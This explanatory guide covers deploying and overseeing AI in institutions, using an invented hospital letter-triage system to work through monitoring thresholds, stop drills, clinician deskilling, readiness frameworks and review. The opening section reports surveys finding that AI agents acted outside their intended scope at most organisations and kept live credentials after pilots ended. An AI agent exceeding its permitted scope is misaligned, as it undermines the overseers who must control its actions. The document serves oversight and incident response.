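The survey's headline finding is that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. According to TechInformed, that figure combines the 29% that reported a measurable impact with the 36% that caught a near miss before it had one. Just over a third knew of no such action, but this is weak reassurance because these organisations may not have a list of their agents.

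EY's 65% who could halt an agent and EMA's 32% who could contain one within minutes may both be right, because EMA's question included detecting the problem, which has to happen before anyone knows to halt the agent. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and detection and response took hours or days. Adopting AI quickly may add to the difficulty. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 25% of the companies that had quickly deployed AI reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions, according to Help Net Security.

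EMA also found that organisations had paused or abandoned about 31% of their agent pilots. Many of these agents had real credentials that nobody removed, though the published summaries don't give a number.

### Monitoring when the true answer comes late or never

The hospital learns about false alarms the same day, because clinicians read every flagged letter. It may learn about a missed urgent letter only weeks later, when the patient comes to a routine appointment or the emergency department. If the patient moves away or dies at home, perhaps nobody will look at the letter again.

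Institutions can't always learn whether a decision was right. A bank sees which of its borrowers repay, but it can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants just below the cut-off and track whether they repay. The bank will lose money on some of these loans, but without them it can't tell whether its model is turning away good customers.

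The hospital's staff can notice changes sooner by tracking the number of flags a day, the system's version number, the share of unreadable scans and the system's average confidence. If the number of flags falls from 61 a day to 40 and stays there, someone should find out why. But a steady 61 doesn't prove that the system is working well, because staff can find the letters it missed only by reading unflagged ones.

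### How quickly the hospital would notice

Suppose a senior clinician carefully rereads a random 10% of the unflagged letters each working day, without seeing the system's scores or a colleague's decision. At six minutes each, those 44 letters take about 4.4 hours, a third of the 13 hours a day that the hospital hoped to save.

The system misses 2 urgent letters a day, so the clinician should find about 4 misses in 20 working days. If the system starts missing twice as many, the clinician should find about 8, so 8 seems a natural threshold for an alarm.

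The actual number varies by chance, however. If the misses are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. With an average of 4, the clinician will find 8 or more misses in about 5% of months, so the hospital gets a false alarm about once every year and a half. If the average rises to 8, the clinician will find 8 or more in only about 55% of months. In the other 45%, the hospital keeps using the system as before, although the average number of misses has doubled.

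The table shows what happens with other choices. Each month has 20 working days.

| Unflagged letters reread | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching a doubling in that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 misses | 21% | 81% |
| 10% | 8 misses | 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 10 misses | 1% | 28% |
| 20% | 14 misses | 3% | 73% |

A lower alarm threshold catches more real problems, but a threshold of 6 would cause nearly three false alarms a year, and staff might stop taking the alarm seriously. Rereading 20% of the letters improves both figures but takes twice as long.

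If the doubling lasts, the alarm at 8 has a 79% chance of going off within two months and a 91% chance within three. Under the hospital's plan to review 176 unflagged letters a day, a doubling would leave about 52 urgent letters in the routine pile every four weeks instead of 26, and the conditions of use allow only 28. By the end of three months, about 77 extra patients would have waited in the wrong queue.

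These figures also assume that the senior clinician recognises every urgent letter. If she overlooks one in five, the expected counts fall to 3.2 and 6.4, and the alarm at 8 catches a doubling only 31% of the time. The hospital should plant a few known errors in her sample to measure how often she misses them.

Staff can learn more from the same reading by adding the months together. Three months with 7 misses each would never trigger an alarm set at 8, but they total 21 when only 12 are expected, and a total that high would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of how far each result is above or below the expected value. Kudo, Ide and colleagues used such sums in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* to follow doctors' detection rates over three years.

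The clinicians' daily review provides another count without extra work. In the 176 unflagged letters about which the system is least confident, they should find about 30 urgent ones every four weeks. If the system's misses doubled, they would find about 60, a difference too large to blame on chance. But if an update made the system confidently wrong, the missed letters would be outside the 176 and the count might not change, so the hospital still needs the random sample. The hospital also needs to investigate a fall in the count, because the system may have improved or the clinicians may have started to skim.

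The owner should decide before launch what each alarm leads to. When the count reaches 8, clinicians could go back to reading every letter for a week while the system runs with its output hidden. At their usual 60% catch rate, they would find about 8 letters that the system had missed if its performance hadn't changed, and about 17 if its misses had doubled. Patients would be safer while staff found out whether the system had got worse. If a patient dies after the system misses a letter, the owner should act without waiting for a monthly count.

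### The stop procedure and the drill

The owner can stop the system without asking anyone, but other people then have to do most of the work. The hospital can write the procedure on one page and measure each step in a drill.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | What the drill measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Owner or deputy | Phones the IT engineer on call, who disconnects the system from the booking software | Minutes from the call to the last label |
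| Change over | Clinicians | Read every new letter without labels | Letters unread at the end of the day |
| Hold the queue | Booking clerks | Set aside letters labelled "routine" that have no appointment yet | Whether any routine bookings went out after the stop |
| Keep the evidence | IT | Copies the logs, settings and version number before anyone repairs anything | Whether a colleague can reconstruct one letter's path |
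| Find patients | Clinical safety officer | Lists every letter processed since the system last worked properly | Hours until the list is complete |
| Report | Owner | Tells the medical director, the vendor and any authority that the law requires | Whether the phone numbers work |
| Restart | Owner | Records the cause, the repair and the new test results | Whether anyone could restart the system without this record |

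The changeover is likely to be the hardest step. Clinicians spend about 12 hours a day on letters with the system and would need 25 without it. Without the extra 13 hours, they will read about 240 of the 500 letters on the first day. If they read in random order, the remaining 260 will include about 13 urgent ones. The hospital needs a list of people who can come in at short notice, and money to pay them. Until those people arrive, a simple search for alarming phrases can help the clinicians decide which letters to read first.

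Going back to the vendor's previous version may be quicker, but it helps only if the new version caused the problem. If the scanner is dropping the second page of each letter, the old version will miss the same patients.

An agent can also stop halfway through a task. The booking agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment without booking a new one, so staff need a list of unfinished tasks. IT should close the program and revoke the agent's credentials, in case another copy is still running.

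The hospital can hold its first drill during the silent trial, when clinicians are already reading every letter and a mistake won't delay anyone's care. Later drills should happen at awkward times, such as a Sunday evening when the owner is on holiday. If everyone knows the date and the best engineer is waiting by the phone, the hospital will learn little about how it would handle a real failure.

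Few organisations seem to have practised responding to an AI failure. Grant Thornton's *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging* reports a survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026. Nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures. Grant Thornton sells advice on such plans, and the answers were self-reported. Leaders had more reason to overstate their testing than to understate it, so the true share may be even lower.

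Many companies have incident playbooks but haven't adapted them to problems such as invented output, bias or a gradual loss of accuracy, according to Recamara in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. An ordinary IT plan often starts when a system goes down, but the hospital's system could miss twice as many patients while every server works. At least one drill should therefore start with a bad monthly count and no technical fault.

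### Finding and compensating the people affected

Suppose the hospital discovers that an update ten days ago doubled the system's misses. Since the update, the system has left 4,390 letters unflagged. Clinicians have read 1,760 of these, leaving 2,630 unread.

On the hospital's assumptions, about 18 urgent letters are still in the routine pile. Clinicians have already read about 14 of them without recognising the urgency, and about 4 are unread. A careful second reading should therefore start with the 1,760 letters that clinicians have already read, which would take about 176 hours at six minutes each. The update may have changed which letters the system is unsure about, so staff should first read a random sample from both groups to check that this order makes sense.

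When staff find a missed patient, they should arrange the urgent appointment that day and investigate later. A clinician should then tell the patient and the family doctor what went wrong, what it could mean for the patient's health and whom to call with questions. In England, a legal duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell patients when an incident in their care has caused significant harm. The hospital should also tell patients who seem unharmed, because they may have symptoms that no one has asked about.

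The remedy people are owed depends on how much the error harmed them. An early appointment and an apology may be enough for a patient who wasn't harmed. A patient whose cancer grew during the delay may need further treatment, an independent review of the case and compensation. The hospital shouldn't make patients prove that the software caused the delay, because only the hospital has the logs.

Correcting a wrong decision often doesn't undo all its effects. If a benefits office wrongly stops a family's payments for two months, paying the arrears doesn't cancel the late fees on their rent. The office may also have told another agency that the family was no longer eligible, and that agency may have acted on it. Staff should find out who else received the wrong decision and correct it there too.

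The search won't find everyone, so people also need a way to ask for their case to be reopened. Their requests should go to someone who can change the result and must answer by a fixed date. The institution should record how it found each affected person. If most came forward themselves, its monitoring is missing too much, and there are probably others who never realised anything had gone wrong.

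### Why the fallback gets worse with time

The hospital's fallback depends on clinicians who can still find urgent letters without help. They may get worse at this if they rarely do it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

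Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, but after adjustment this was not significantly different from the rate before the tool was introduced.

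The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the missed growths mattered.

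Later studies haven't reproduced the decline, but they were not exact repeats. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The team, which included Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure is easier to collect but less well tested. Experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, and about 17 months of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

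Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms and found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. They cautioned in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of whether using AI weakens unaided detection differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle the question.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because they tested doctors after AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital planning a fallback, because if the system fails, clinicians who relied on its flags the day before have to work without them at once, much like the Polish doctors on days without AI. Reading letters is also a different skill from watching a moving image,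 so the hospital can't use these studies to estimate how much skill its own clinicians might lose.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with AI switched off and separate measurements of performance with and without it, in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The hospital could have clinicians read all 500 letters without labels one day a month while the system runs in the background. This takes about 13 extra hours and provides about 300 urgent letters a year for comparing the clinicians with the system. Senior clinicians would have to check a sample for urgent letters that both had missed.

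The monthly day also tests whether the hospital still has enough people. Once the system saves 13 hours a day, managers will want to use those hours for something else, and after a year the extra readers may have left or taken on full clinics. If the hospital finds a shortage on a planned day, the owner has time to hire or train someone before the system fails. New clinicians should learn to sort letters without the system before they start using it, or they will have no earlier skill to fall back on.

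## Deciding whether to go live

By this point, the hospital's accountable owner has test results, a plan for human review and a way to switch the system off. Some evidence can only come from live use, so the owner has to decide how much use the current evidence supports.

### Four possible decisions

If the only choices are yes and no, people who have spent a year on a project will push for yes. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, a workshop paper on AI in public institutions, propose four stages, which correspond to these decisions:

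| Decision | What staff may do with the output | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | The system has a serious fault that no control fixes, or the benefit is too small for the risk |
| Internal testing only | Compare it with the right answers, while nobody who handles the cases sees it | Nobody knows how often the system errs on the institution's own cases |
| Limited pilot | Use it on live cases, with limits on time, on the number of cases or on how far they rely on it | The tests went well, but nobody knows how people will work with it |
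| Wider use | Rely on it for every case that the deployment conditions include | The pilot met targets that the owner set before it began |

An institution can also move a live AI system back to an earlier stage. In 2026 the US Department of Veterans Affairs moved back or retired four live, high-impact AI uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

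Duke Health in North Carolina has used staged decisions for years. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes its process as four phases, including a silent trial, with checkpoints between them. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, by Duke's team, reports that 52 models were under this process at the time of publication. A hospital system can evidently run staged review for dozens of models, though how many models were stopped at the checkpoints can't be determined from that count.

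### Conditions that block, narrow or need watching

Every project reaches this decision with gaps in its preparation. Legara and her co-authors distinguish gaps that block deployment, gaps that limit its scope and gaps that staff can monitor. To sort them, the owner can ask whether a smaller or more closely supervised use would prevent the harm a gap could cause. If so, the gap limits the scope of deployment; otherwise, it blocks deployment. Monitoring is enough only when any harm would develop slowly and staff could reverse it.

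The invented hospital might sort its gaps like this:

| What is missing | Effect | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| A legal basis for sending patients' letters to the vendor | Blocks | Sends no letters until its lawyers have settled the question |
| Anyone who can switch the system off at weekends | Narrows | Uses the system only on weekdays until a deputy is on call |
| A precise measure of how many missed letters reviewers catch | Narrows | Has clinicians read every letter |
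| Enough test letters about patients who need an interpreter | Narrows | Has clinicians read these letters without the system |
| Evidence on whether clinicians will lose skill | Needs watching | Tests them one day a month without the system |

As the launch date approaches, project teams will be tempted to reclassify gaps that should block the launch as items that only need watching. Each item that needs watching should therefore have a number that triggers action, a named person who checks it and a date for the first check, so that the hospital acts on the gap as well as recording it.

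A single readiness score would hide the gaps that should block launch. A hospital with excellent training, staffing and equipment could score 90% and still have no right to use the letters. Ontario's scoring of AI scribes had this flaw: a product could pass with no points for accuracy. *AEGIS*, a system for governing medical AI that changes after launch, sets minimum safety requirements that must be met, separate from its other quality checks.

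General ratings of an organisation's readiness for AI have a similar problem. In *Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026), 982 people used five-point scales to rate the complexity of up to 17 AI and robotics challenges and the community's readiness for them. When someone rated a challenge one point more complex than their own average, they rated readiness for it about 0.21 points lower. But people who gave higher complexity ratings overall didn't systematically report lower readiness, so comparing people's averages would have hidden the link. The survey measured opinions and didn't audit what the communities could do, but it still supports asking about readiness for one use at a time.

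### The Institutional Alignment Readiness framework

Legara, Jose and Martinez call their framework Institutional Alignment Readiness. It assesses whether a particular institution can use a particular system at a particular scale, and it has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What to check | How a project fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve or stop the system, whether it fits the daily work, and whether staff can be trained in time | The model works, but approvals stall or the school year starts without it |
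| Data ecosystem maturity | Whether the institution can obtain, share and label enough data about the people it serves | A promising model never gets data from the places where staff would use it |
| Human oversight capacity | Whether qualified reviewers exist, can overrule the system and have somewhere to refer people | Review exists in name only |
| Fiscal sustainability | Who pays for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The system decays when the project money ends |
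| Regulatory alignment readiness | Whether consent, privacy, data sharing and appeals are settled | Lawyers halt or shrink the project late |

The dimensions depend on one another. An institution may need a legal basis before it can collect representative data, and privacy rules may determine which staff can see a score and therefore who can act on it.

The framework comes from two projects in a large public education system. In the first, software estimated young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs so that schools could refer children who might need help. The team had an early model within the project's first two months, after one school visit. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and work around the school calendar. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. The team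 chose not to expand faster because the training data covered too narrow a range of places. It also had to settle whether schools had anywhere to refer the children and whether they could legally share data so similar to health records.

The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they may struggle to learn. The team had dropped its first idea because the necessary data didn't exist. The new tool reached a limited pilot, but internal reviewers set conditions for going further. The team had to restrict who could see a child's risk score, compare the tool with existing screening, avoid stigmatising labels, and arrange consent and formal referrals. It also had to plan how to keep the project going when leaders changed.

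Referral capacity matters because flagging a child doesn't help if no specialist has time to see them. It may even harm the child if teachers start to treat them as a slow learner.

These cases make the framework plausible but don't test it. Legara and her colleagues derived the five dimensions from the same two projects they use as illustrations, and neither project had reached wide use. Without a comparison between institutions that met the conditions and institutions that didn't, nobody can say how well the framework predicts success. Two cases are also too few to support the claim that each dimension is necessary. All three researchers work at an AI research centre in the Philippine Department of Education. Their operational experience gives them details an outsider would miss, but they also have reason to think the projects' delays were justified. The framework has no thresholds or weights,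 and for now it is best used as a list of questions. The researchers say that independent teams need to try it in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends it for general use.

### The hospital's decision

The hospital's conditions allow at most one urgent letter a day to stay in the routine pile. Suppose senior clinicians reread a large sample of letters during the silent trial and estimate that the existing process, in which clinicians read all 500 letters unaided, leaves 1.5 urgent letters a day there (another invented figure). Reviewers caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, which is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 36%.

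| Way of working | Urgent letters left a day if reviewers catch 60% | If they catch 36% | Hours of reading a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Flagged letters only | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Flagged letters and the 176 least certain unflagged ones | 0.92 | 1.35 | 12 |
| All 500 letters, with the system's flags | 0.8 | 1.28 | 25 |

The third row is a good reason for wider use. It meets the target at the best estimate, and even at the low catch rate it leaves fewer urgent letters than the existing process, with half the work.

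However, the row also assumes that clinicians recognise all 23 urgent letters that the system flags, which they don't do now. They currently miss 1.5 urgent letters a day. If they catch 60% of the two that the system misses, those two account for 0.8 of the 1.5, and the other 0.7 must be among the 23. The hospital expects the flags to fix this by prompting a second look. If the flags don't help, the third row's figure rises from 0.92 to 1.62 missed urgent letters a day, which is worse than the existing process. The silent trial couldn't test this because it hid the flags.

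The hospital should therefore run a limited pilot in which clinicians still read every letter. For the first week, they use the system on 50 letters a day, so that a technical fault affects few patients. For the next eight weeks, they use it on all of them:

1. Clinicians judge the 61 flagged letters and the 176 least certain unflagged ones in one queue, without seeing the flags.
2. A second clinician rereads any flagged letter that the first marked as routine.
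3. Other clinicians read the remaining 263 letters the same day, before a clerk books anything.
4. A senior clinician checks the flagged letters that both readers marked as routine.

The second and fourth steps add about four hours a day to the 25. The third step takes 13 hours a day and, if the estimates are right, will find only about seven urgent letters in eight weeks. The hospital pays for it in case they are wrong. The third step also keeps the readers in their jobs, so the hospital can end the pilot without a backlog.

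If the flags prove useless, patients should be about as safe as they are now. But the pilot may still leave more than one urgent letter a day, so the owner has to write separate conditions for it. These could require the pilot to do no worse than the existing 1.5 a day, and could end its approval after nine weeks. The owner should state openly that this standard is lower than the one the hospital set for wider use.

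Pilots can also make a project harder to stop. According to *When the AI Is Ready, But the Institution Is Not*, an essay introducing the readiness framework, leaders who have spent money on a pilot and attached their names to it start to treat continuing as the default. The essay recommends assessing readiness before the pilot and using the pilot to test defined uncertainties. The hospital can do this by deciding now how it will act on each result. Staff place one seeded letter a day among the 176 until they have used 50.

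| Seeded letters caught | What the result means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 36 or more | The catch rate is very probably above the 56% that the plan requires | Wider use, if the other results are good |
| 21 to 35 | The plan may or may not meet the target | Change how clinicians review, then test again with 50 new letters |
| 20 or fewer | The plan would very probably miss the target | Return to internal testing |

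The hospital has about a 5% chance of reaching 36 if the true catch rate is 60%, and about a 94% chance if it is 80%. It should therefore give clinicians more time for each letter or a better screen before the pilot, then use the pilot to find out whether the change worked. If the result is middling, it could have a second clinician read the 176 letters too.

Two other results would count against wider use. The first is more than four flagged urgent letters getting past both readers in eight weeks, which would leave the plan no margin at a 60% catch rate. The second is clinicians finding 20 urgent letters, instead of about seven, among those the plan would leave unread, which would mean the system's confidence is a poor guide to where its mistakes are. Serious harm to a patient would stop the pilot at once.

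The pilot should run long enough to collect the number of cases the test needs. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians complained that their hospitals chose an AI scribe before they had time to assess it. A few comments are weak evidence of how often this happens, but a hospital can avoid the problem by calculating the number of cases before it sets the pilot's end date.

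### What waiting costs

Many clinicians would object that these precautions also harm patients. By the best estimates, the existing process leaves 0.7 more urgent letters a day in the routine pile than the pilot would. If a committee postpones the pilot for a month because one signature is missing, about 21 more patients wait in the wrong queue. Nobody will investigate the committee for this, although the project might end if the software harmed as many patients.

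The objection holds for delay before the pilot, so the hospital should set a deadline for each approval and record the expected harm from missing it. The objection is weaker against the pilot, because patients benefit from the flags while it runs. The pilot mainly takes up clinicians' time, and the thirteen hours it uses each day would be enough for 39 appointments of 20 minutes.

The answer would also be different at a hospital with a worse starting point. If six urgent letters a day already went unread because the hospital had too few clinicians, reading every letter would not be a realistic backstop. Going live with the 176-letter plan could then be safer, even with the low catch rate.

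Delay can also push staff towards unapproved tools, as the AWS interviews with executives suggested. A clinician who has waited three months for an approved tool might paste a patient's letter into a public chatbot, where the hospital can't check the answer or protect the data.

AWS sells AI services and chose which executives to interview. The interviews can show that some managers believe this happens, but not how many teams do it or whether faster approval stops them. One interview suggests that it may not stop them all, since people at Boston University evidently still use other tools even though the university provides approved ones. According to Help Net Security, the university's chief information officer estimated that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some with the university's systems and "some of it going rogue".

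### Review in proportion to risk

An institution can reduce delay by reviewing low-risk uses quickly and spending more time on riskier ones. According to an AWS interview with its chief data officer, the Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts projects with a few questions, such as whether a use involves personal data, whether it runs live and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls.

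*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version at a large US health system. A data scientist first goes through ten screening questions, including whether the tool could cause more than minor harm, whether it supports diagnosis or treatment, and whether users would struggle to understand its output. If every answer is no, the tool counts as low-risk and skips the in-depth review. Otherwise, the data scientist and the manager who wants the tool examine the evidence more closely. High-risk tools go to a committee, which can approve them under strict conditions, limit them to a pilot or research study, or refuse them.

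About half of the tools reviewed so far took the short route. This must save a lot of time, but the figure doesn't show how many of those tools should have taken that route. Wells and his co-authors acknowledge that the method depends on the diligence and expertise of the people who answer the questions.

A misleading answer at intake can send a dangerous tool down the wrong route. One in-depth question asks whether a workflow automates an action without human review in a way that could harm patients. The hospital's referral manager might honestly answer no, thinking only of the flagged letters. But under the original design, unflagged letters would go to the routine list unread, so the correct answer is yes and the tool is high-risk.

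The US government's inventories show how widely such judgments can vary. The Department of Health and Human Services rated 2 of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. One of the health department's tools processes reports about the safety of children who have left its care. In 2024 the department described a similar tool that would also recommend which reports to prioritise. The new entry doesn't mention priorities, and officials judged the use not high-impact. They may be right if the tool now only extracts facts, but if it still influences the order in which staff read reports, help for a child in danger could be delayed. FedScoop could not establish whether the department had misclassified anything, and the department didn't answer its questions.

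An institution can also reclassify a tool instead of fixing it. Around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum practices, the Department of Energy changed two live uses from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from those practices. Both involved Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and the new label may well be correct for ordinary office work. But without seeing the reasons, an outsider can't tell whether the department was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

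Whether an AI tool counts as high-impact sometimes depends on how people use it after launch. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies in August 2026 that AI summaries of job applications are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials just ratify the output, the use is high-impact. The distinction is sensible, but an agency has to predict at intake how carefully busy officials will review the records. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency rated a tool low-risk because of human review, it should drop that rating when the reviewers leave.

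Proportionate review is still better than giving every tool the same slow examination, which would use up reviewers' time on room-booking software. To make it safer, someone other than the manager who wants the tool should answer the screening questions, using the workflow map. The institution should repeat the questions whenever the use or the staffing changes.

The institution should also select some tools rated low-risk at random for a full review. Suppose 5 of 100 tools on the short route don't belong there. A random sample of 10 has a 42% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has a 68% chance. If reviewers find one, they should identify the question that missed it and recheck other tools with the same answer to that question.

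### The evidence to ask for

A decision-maker who checks only whether the required documents exist can approve an unsafe system. *Audit-as-code* tested a rule that passed AI models whenever those documents were present. The rule had a false-pass rate of 41%, letting through models with problems such as leaks of personal data or large differences between groups. The researchers defined safety themselves and were comparing the rule with a stricter one of their own, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

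*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the version in use, along with a formal authorisation, a named owner and a log of changes. The list below adds records of what happened when staff tested the controls, which also help answer the five questions about whether a control works. Each item should have a date and the name of the person who produced it.

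| Record to ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The path of one real case through the work | What happens to a case if nobody acts on it |
| The completed risk screening | Answers from someone who didn't request the system, with reasons |
| The signed deployment conditions, and a log of excluded cases that the software refused | An expiry date, and at least one refusal during testing |
| The vendor's test results and the version number now installed | The same version in both |
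| The results of the local test, case by case | Every serious miss, and who decided the right answer |
| The error count for the existing process | The same definition of an error as in the system's test |
| The results of the seeded errors | How many staff planted as well as how many reviewers caught |
| The reviewers' rota for an ordinary week | Enough hours to read the planned number of cases |
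| The independent reviewers' objections | The owner's written reply to each, and what changed |
| The timings from the last stop drill | Who switched the system off, and how much work was left that evening |
| One past case reconstructed from the logs | An explanation by someone who had no part in it |
| The approved budget for the year after the pilot | Money for monitoring, retraining and extra staff if the system stops |
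| The list of missing conditions | A closing date for each one that blocked, and a name and a trigger for each one to watch |
| The last project that this review refused or cut back | What the reviewers found, and what the institution did differently |
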